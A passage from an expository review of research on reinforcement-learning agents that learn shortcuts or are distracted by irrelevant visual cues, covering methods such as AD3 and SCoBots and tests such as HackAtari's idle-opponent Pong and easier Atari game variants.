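The first part changes in response to the agent's action $a_t$. The second changes in response to an "implicit action" $a^-_t$, which stands for whatever the distractor is doing. The network isn't given $a^-_t$, so it has to infer it. One component takes two successive states and the agent's action, and produces a short code for $a^-_t$. Another predicts the second state from the first state, the agent's action and the code. Because the agent's action already accounts for the agent's own movement and the code has little capacity, the code comes to describe the remaining movement. The policy then uses only the first part, $z^+$.

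On four tasks with four seeds each, AD3 was the only one of the five methods tested that did well both with driving videos and with the second robot. One of the other four used bisimulation to group equivalent states. With the second robot, the next best was Dreamer, a world-model method that doesn't try to remove distractors. Wang and colleagues suggest that Dreamer keeps all the useful information, while the other methods may discard some of it.

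They also varied the action that drives the second part of the model. When they used the agent's own action for both parts, the two parts swapped roles, and the one meant for the task contained mostly the distractor. When they used no action, the task part contained everything, including the distractor. The recorded robot's true actions gave a nearly perfect separation, and the inferred codes worked about as well. The inferred codes led to a higher score than the true actions on Cheetah Run, one of the two tasks in this comparison. In another test, the researchers combined the agent's actions from one recording with the codes from another. In the predicted video, each robot moved as it had in the recording that its actions or codes came from.

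Whether the agent controls something is a good guide to its relevance in these tasks because the reward depends on the agent's own body. It would be less reliable in Pong, where the ball is very important but the agent influences it only when the paddle hits it. In the two-ball version without extra rewards, the unrewarded ball bounces off the agent's paddle exactly as the rewarded one does. The agent therefore controls both equally, and SPD's inferred actions would not help much to tell them apart. AD3 also trains the task part to predict reward, and only that signal could separate the two balls.

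The three approaches can't be ranked by their published scores. MaDi was trained without distractors and tested with them, AD3 was trained with them, and SPD was evaluated in both settings but with different videos and a different set of tasks.

### Value-based and policy-gradient agents

Few of these experiments compare value-based and policy-gradient methods under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues came closest by giving DQN and the three policy-gradient methods the same frames and convolutional layers. However, the algorithms still differed in their usual ways in training data and exploration, and the agents were not compared at equal skill. Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between two software versions of the same algorithms, so a gap between DQN and PPO could be partly due to the software.

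Stone and colleagues gave SAC and QT-Opt identical image-processing layers and the same amount of experience. QT-Opt did better with the combined distractors, while SAC was more robust to colours it had not seen in training. Although SAC is an actor-critic method and QT-Opt is value-based, both learned their visual features by estimating Q-values, because only the critic's error trains the image-processing layers in this version of SAC. The agents' settings may also have affected the results, because other researchers had tuned SAC with DrQ for learning from images, whereas QT-Opt's settings came from tasks without images.

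The same is true of MaDi, where the critic trains both the mask and the visual features. The main results for SPD come from SAC agents in which the critic but not the actor trains the visual features, though Kim and colleagues report that the method works with PPO too. Most of the evidence on remedies therefore concerns features that value estimation has shaped.

The two-ball experiment used only A2C. The worthless ball, unlike the bricks in Breakout, predicts no future points, so an agent that estimates values has no more reason to encode it than one that learns a policy directly. DQN may therefore attend to the ball no more than A2C does, although the Breakout results might suggest otherwise. Training DQN on the same game until it plays as well as A2C, and then running both agents through the 100 trials, would test this.

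## Cues that work only in training: Pong's opponent and other shortcuts

In the game with two balls, the opponent's paddle showed which ball mattered. The Atari version of Pong has a similar clue. The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is almost always at about the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

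Unlike a distractor, the opponent's paddle carries useful information, but only while the opponent behaves as it did in training. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the right action in training but stops doing so when the environment changes. An agent that relies on a shortcut can still play extremely well in the game it trained on, so its score there doesn't reveal the shortcut.

### A decision tree that ignored the ball

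Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came across this shortcut while testing agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. In these experiments, it took them from the console's memory.
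2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the speed of an object or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree picks the action by asking questions about these numbers, such as whether a distance is greater than 15 pixels.

The researchers train a small neural network on the relations with PPO, then convert it into the tree. After 20 million frames, SCoBots averaged a margin of 17.2 points in Pong, slightly more than the 16.4 points for PPO agents that learned from pixels.

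In one Pong frame, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. During play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was above 0.99.

They suggest that agents prefer the opponent's paddle as a cue because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation fits agents that see pixels better than it fits SCoBots, which got object positions from the game's memory. A simpler explanation is that the reward hardly distinguishes the two cues. Suppose an agent estimates where to put its own paddle as $w_1b+w_2o$, where $b$ is the ball's height and $o$ is the height of the opponent's paddle. If $o$ nearly equals $b$ throughout training, any two weights that add up to 1 work equally well, and which ones the agent learns can depend on chance.

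Because SCoBots work from a list of objects, the researchers could delete the opponent from the list and train again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points, so not seeing the opponent didn't hurt their play. They won with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. This fix requires knowing which object is the problem, and it isn't available for an ordinary network that takes the whole image as input.

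### Why the saliency maps looked right

To check whether ordinary agents used the same shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. PPO agents trained on pixels dropped to about the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped similarly. So did the SCoBots that had trained with the opponent on their list. Yet the saliency maps of PPO and DQN agents in the normal game had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player.

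At least two strategies could produce that map. One agent might follow the ball and look at the opponent to aim past it. Another might copy the opponent's height and use the ball only to judge how soon a point will be scored. All three objects affect the output in both cases, and the map doesn't show what the network uses each one for. In the planted-cue test of Greydanus and colleagues, a bright spot on the hint pixels was enough to show that the agent relied on the hint, because those pixels had no other use. Saliency on the opponent's paddle isn't enough to show a shortcut, because an agent can also use the paddle's position to aim.

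Hiding the opponent is a rather crude test, however. Training never included a Pong screen with only one paddle, and the network might have failed for that reason alone.

### An opponent that stands still

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes how the opponent moves while keeping every object on the screen. In its LazyEnemy version of Pong, the opponent stops moving once it has hit the ball and starts again when the agent returns it. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari makes such changes by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory locations, numbered 21 and 50. The game replaces the value in location 50 at the next step, so only a change to location 21 moves the paddle. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program keeps writing the opponent's old height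 into location 21.

This breaks the link between the two heights at the moment the agent needs it. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 100 and stays there, while the ball travels diagonally and arrives at a height of 40. With the weights from the example above, three agents that are indistinguishable in normal play now move to different heights. The agent that uses only the ball goes to 40, the one that uses only the opponent waits at 100 and misses, and the one that gives both equal weight goes to 70 and probably misses too.

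PPO agents trained on the normal game for 10 million frames fell from an average margin of 16.0 to −12.6 on LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start reached 18.1, so the same algorithm and network can master the changed game. The agents trained on the normal game still won about eight points per game on LazyEnemy, whereas random play gives a margin of about −20. They may have combined information from the ball and the opponent, or returned mainly flat shots, which arrive at roughly the height where the opponent is standing.

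The result is strong evidence that these agents depended on the opponent's movement. It is slightly weaker evidence that they copied the opponent's height, because the network might also respond badly to combinations of ball and paddle positions that never occurred in training. Recording where the agent's paddle goes would help separate these explanations. If the paddle lines up with the motionless opponent, the agent is copying. The network is probably just failing on unfamiliar positions if the paddle's final position varies widely.

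### Easier versions of 17 games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied the same method much more widely. They argue that agents consistently learn shortcuts in Atari games, and that making the games easier exposes these shortcuts. Earlier studies had mostly tested trained agents on harder versions, where a lower score may only reflect the added difficulty.

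The paper's main text mentions 30 changed versions of 17 games, but its list contains 32. Some versions change only colours, while others remove enemies, stop moving objects or rearrange the screen. The agents trained on the normal games for 200 million frames. The researchers then tested three agents per algorithm, running each for ten episodes in every version.

Four of the algorithms are value-based: DQN, C51 and two newer relatives of DQN, called M-DQN and i-DQN. M-DQN lowers the reward for actions that are unlikely under its current policy, and i-DQN learns several successive updates of the Q-values at once. PPO and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods. The study also included SCoBots and several PPO agents that received object masks or lists of objects instead of the normal picture.

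To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online and analysed the results of 128. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for good scores. The table gives typical scores in the normal and changed games. For the agents, these are averages of the middle half of the scores, which reduces the effect of unusually good or bad games.

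| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: idle opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: red ball and paddle | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: red player | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
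| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People did better in 13 of the 15 changed games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player constantly but also raises the reward for robbing a bank. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because they were tired or had memorized safe routes through the old maze.

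The researchers measured the change in performance as

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{changed}}-R_{\text{changed}})-(M_{\text{normal}}-R_{\text{normal}})}{|M_{\text{normal}}-R_{\text{normal}}|}$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play in the same version. In Pong, random play scores −20.6, so DQN is 39.6 points above it in the normal game and 5.6 above it in the changed one. $PC$ is then −0.86, which means that DQN kept 14% of its advantage over random play.

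The next table applies this measure to the published scores for the versions used in the human study. It leaves out Bowling, where random play outscored most of the agents. The last column gives the share of the advantage each algorithm kept in the median game.

| Algorithm | Family | Pong, normal | Pong, idle opponent | Median share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | value-based | 19 | −15 | 4% |
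| M-DQN | value-based | 20 | −16 | 6% |
| i-DQN | value-based | 19 | −18 | 5% |
| C51 | value-based | 5 | −13 | 0% (9 games) |
| PPO | policy-gradient | 18 | −15 | 3% |
| IMPALA | policy-gradient | 9 | 6 | 15% |

The losses are very large for every algorithm. PPO lost about as much as DQN, so value-based and policy-gradient agents don't differ in general. In Pong, only IMPALA was hardly affected by the idle opponent, so training on the game doesn't inevitably produce the shortcut. IMPALA was also a weaker player to begin with.

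### Architecture or algorithm?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing an agent's architecture, or how it gets from input to action, affects its ability to adapt more than changing the algorithm does. SCoBots lost the least overall, 20%. IMPALA, whose network is larger and more complex than the standard one, still averaged above expert human level in the changed games.

This evidence can't separate the algorithm's influence from the network's, because IMPALA differs from DQN in both, and SCoBots don't see pixels at all. It's also unclear which network PPO used. According to the main text, it was DeepMind's 2015 network, but according to the appendix, its convolutional layers were like IMPALA's. If the appendix is correct, PPO lost almost all its performance despite having the kind of network that supposedly made IMPALA robust.

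The researchers also suggest that IMPALA's advantage comes from its correction for off-policy data, its distributed collection of experience and its smoother policy updates, all of which are parts of the algorithm. Training DQN and PPO with each network would be a fairer test.

The two families did respond differently to one change, which moved the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right. DQN kept 9% of its advantage over random play, M-DQN 11% and i-DQN 30%, while IMPALA kept 71% and PPO 81%. PPO's low normal score left less room for a drop, but IMPALA's normal score was the highest of all. The value-based agents seem to have depended more on the exact position of the shields. This result comes from a single game and three agents per algorithm, so it only suggests a direction for further experiments.

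The study also included a version of Breakout with all-red bricks. DQN's score rose slightly, from 123 to 144, and M-DQN's fell only from 284 to 261, but i-DQN's dropped from 259 to 103. By contrast, Beylier and colleagues saw value-based agents collapse almost completely when they recoloured the bricks. The agents came from different training runs, and the new colours may have differed in brightness after conversion to gray. A value-based agent's reliance on the bricks' appearance evidently varies with such details.

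### Does a lower score on an easier game reveal a shortcut?

In Pong, the researchers could identify the cue, explain why it worked in training and break its link with the ball. For most of the other games, they have only a drop in score, which several things besides a shortcut can cause.

The change may remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents earned more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. An agent that learned to do this followed the reward exactly, but it can't earn those points once the monkeys are removed, and it never learned to climb.

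The first *HackAtari* study helps to identify such cases, because it also trained PPO agents directly on the changed games:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on normal game | Trained on normal, tested on changed | Trained and tested on changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: idle opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
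| Freeway: cars of one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, PPO could learn the changed version about as well as the normal one. In the last two, it scored nothing even after training on the changed version, probably because its random exploration never reached the top of the screen, where the remaining reward was. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the agents trained on the normal games had never been rewarded for reaching the end of the level either. The zeros in these two games therefore show that the agents can't find a distant reward, and they aren't evidence of a shortcut.

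An agent's score can also drop because the image is unfamiliar. If the ball turns red, an agent may fail to detect it, even if it had been following the ball for the right reasons. Relying on the ball's original brightness is a very different fault from watching the opponent, though it could also be called a shortcut. Agents that received object masks help to distinguish the two failures. With masks that show only where the objects are, PPO scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the player turned red, while the version trained on pixels fell from 99 to −1. In Breakout, the masked agents' score barely changed, from 259 to 256, when the ball and paddle turned red.

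Masks didn't help when the game itself changed in Freeway and Kangaroo. The same kind of agent scored 33 in Freeway but 0 with stopped cars, and 8,425 in Kangaroo but 0 without enemies. In Pong, its score fell only from 19 to 12 against the idle opponent, a much smaller drop than for PPO agents trained on pixels. The opponent's paddle was still in the input, so removing a cue isn't the only way to make an agent rely on it less. The masks may have made the ball easier to find.

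Freeway shows how hard it is to infer a particular shortcut from scores. PPO and IMPALA both scored above 30 in normal traffic, and two versions with stopped cars should make crossing the road trivial. In one, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA 35. In the other, which parks the cars at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. An agent that waits for a car to pass before it moves will do well in traffic but get stuck if the car never moves, so it can fail without having relied on the wrong object.

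People don't have to rely on such rules, because they already know what cars and roads are and have more general experience with games than an agent trained on a single game. When an agent fails where a person succeeds, the reason may therefore be that it lacks background knowledge rather than that it learned a false cue.

Blüml and colleagues use their human study to answer the objection that the changed games might be harder. They reason that if people keep or improve their scores, the changed game can't be harder, so an agent that fails must have been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons. They argue that agents need built-in assumptions similar to people's prior knowledge, for example about objects and causes, so they don't consider that knowledge an unfair advantage. They cite the masked agents as evidence that representing the game as objects helps but isn't enough.

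The human study supports them well in some games. On the changed version, people doubled their score in Freeway and earned five times as much in Kangaroo. In other games they played too badly for the comparison to mean much. The Pong players lost heavily in both versions, and their scores overlap widely. In Boxing, the average person did worse than random play both times, yet the formula gives an improvement of 53% because the second score was less bad. People also played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which may explain some of their improvement.

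A game can become easier for people and still be unfamiliar to the agent. The drops in performance show beyond reasonable doubt that Atari agents learn policies that fit their training game very closely. To attribute a drop to a shortcut, researchers also need to identify a specific cue and run a test that changes it while leaving the rest of the game as it was. The idle opponent comes close to meeting that standard, but many of the other changes don't.

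### Backgrounds and displays that track progress

In a game that always runs the same way, any part of the picture that tracks the agent's progress can serve as a shortcut for choosing the next action, whether or not it is a moving object. Suppose a racing game has a sharp left turn 40 seconds after the start, just as a row of trees comes into view. An agent could learn to steer left when the on-screen clock shows 40 or when the trees appear, without looking at the road. If the clock then starts at a different number, or the trees are somewhere else, the agent drives off the track.

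This problem is called observational overfitting, which Beylier and colleagues describe as reliance on spurious features that correlate with reward. An agent has some incentive to ignore a random video background, but none to ignore a clock that makes its estimates more accurate. The displayed score in Amidar and the level backgrounds in Ninja may have been such cues.

Varying the levels doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. CoinRun, another Procgen game, changes its layouts and graphics from level to level, but Delfosse and colleagues cite experiments in which agents learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was in training, instead of to the coin, which was the actual goal. To prevent this, the training levels have to vary the relation between the cue and the goal, for example by moving the coin.

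### Body position and vision in a simulated arm

Agents with several senses can also use one of them as a shortcut. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints. The agents received camera images and proprioception, the body's sense of its own position, here data such as joint angles and forces. In one task, the arm faced a display and four coloured buttons, and the agent had four seconds to press the button indicated by the display's colour.

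The agents gave more attention to proprioception than to vision. This makes sense because the buttons never moved, so an agent needed vision only to see the colour of the display and could then move its arm to a learned position. In another task, parking a remote-controlled car with a joystick, the agents attended first to proprioception, while they were learning to reach the joystick, and then to vision, when they began to earn rewards for parking. Proprioception couldn't replace vision in this task because the arm's position doesn't show where the car is.

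To test whether the fixed buttons were responsible, the researchers trained other agents on a version in which the buttons shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. These agents gave significantly more attention to the buttons ($p=0.009$). The difference between the groups' averages was large, at 1.31 within-group standard deviations (Cohen's $d=-1.31$, negative because the fixed-button average was lower). The paper calls the test paired, but the $p$-value matches an unpaired test with ten agents per group, which is the appropriate test for agents trained separately.

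The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. The two scores come from different agents, each tested on the task it had trained on, so unlike the drop in Pong, this gap shows that the task with moving buttons is harder to learn. Since the agents with moving buttons had barely learned their task, the difference in attention may also partly reflect a difference in skill.

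Beylier and colleagues say that the reliance on proprioception "could be an instance of overfitting to redundant cues". The agents trained with fixed buttons could be tested more directly by moving the buttons during play. If the arm still reached for the old positions, that would show that the agents had learned where the buttons were and were no longer using vision to find them.
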